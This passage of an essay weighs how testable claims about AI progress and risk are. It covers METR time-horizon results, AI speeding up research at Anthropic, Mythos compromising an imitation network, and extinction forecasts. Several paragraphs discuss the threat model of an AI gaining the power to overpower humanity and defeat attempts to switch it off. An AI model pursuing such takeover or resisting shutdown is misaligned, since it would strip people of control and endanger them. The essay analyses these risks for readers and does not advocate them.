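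In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued for a year, the time horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Anyone who says the companies invented the rapid progress would have to explain these results, which come from models the public can use.

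A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, though it may finish them in much less than 27 hours. METR also found that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

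METR's measurements also let people check forecasts that give a number and a date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By March she thought this was far too cautious, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. She said so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), but warned that the model's true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, but the tasks had become harder in the meantime, so her revised view may still have been right.

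METR has also examined Anthropic's claim that AI is speeding up its own research. METR's staff saw a great deal of confidential evidence and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check most of its reasoning.

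### What a test can settle

The claims in these cases differ in how far anyone can check them.

| Claim | What would settle it | What people knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack found with Mythos seriously weakens HAWK | Running the published code | It does, and the designers withdrew HAWK |
| Mythos can take over a small, weakly defended network | A trial on an imitation network | It can |
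| Mythos can break into well-defended systems | The same trial with active defenders | The AI Security Institute could not say, and planned such trials |
| AI has found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Publication of the details | A government agency confirmed it, but the public can't check |
| AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade | No test that anyone has proposed | Nobody knows |

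In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Nobody can check the warning yet, but security agencies keep records of attacks, so the companies have risked being visibly wrong. The warning would be easier to judge if they had said how large an increase they expected.

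Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is much harder to judge, and waiting ten years would barely help. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance over that decade at 10% and another at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the listener should raise the chance that the lower estimate was right only from 50% to about 53%, because survival was likely under both.

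A test of whether AI could overpower humanity would settle only part of a forecast of extinction, because the AI would also have to use that ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have this ability within ten years, and a 20% chance that an AI that had it would kill everyone. Their overall estimate is 10%. If a test proved that AI had the ability, the estimate would rise to 20%. That would be terrible news, but it would still leave an 80% chance of survival. The rest of the forecast depends on what the AI would do with its power and whether anyone could stop it.

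No real test has shown an AI anywhere near able to defeat everyone who tried to switch it off. The AI Security Institute showed that Mythos could take over a small imitation network with no defenders, and the HAWK result showed that it could help find a mathematical flaw that experts had missed. These findings should make people take the danger somewhat more seriously, because an AI that could do neither would be much less of a threat.

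Readers can easily miss the gap between a confirmed result and a forecast when both appear in the same article. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, starts with METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. He then says that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from being able to improve itself fully, and that if this happens so quickly, it will probably kill everyone. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR's finding supports his starting point, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing, and it isn't evidence about whether the resulting AI would kill anyone.

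Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. After reading about Hubinger's estimate, Saka (2026) wrote in *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* that he was fed up with such statements from AI leaders. Impatience is understandable after several false alarms, and a speaker's record is a good reason to give the next warning less weight. But the feared wave of machine-written propaganda failed to appear in 2019 because of what GPT-2 could do and what people wanted from it. We can't infer from either whether a much more capable model can break into a network seven years later. Testing the later model can settle that, even for people who have stopped trusting the company, as the numerical example of an independent test showed.

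Companies could make more of their warnings testable. Anthropic could name in advance the abilities that would make it think extinction more likely, say when it expects models to have them, and let an outside body publish the test results. It could also name the results that would make it less worried, which would be harder to dismiss as advertising.
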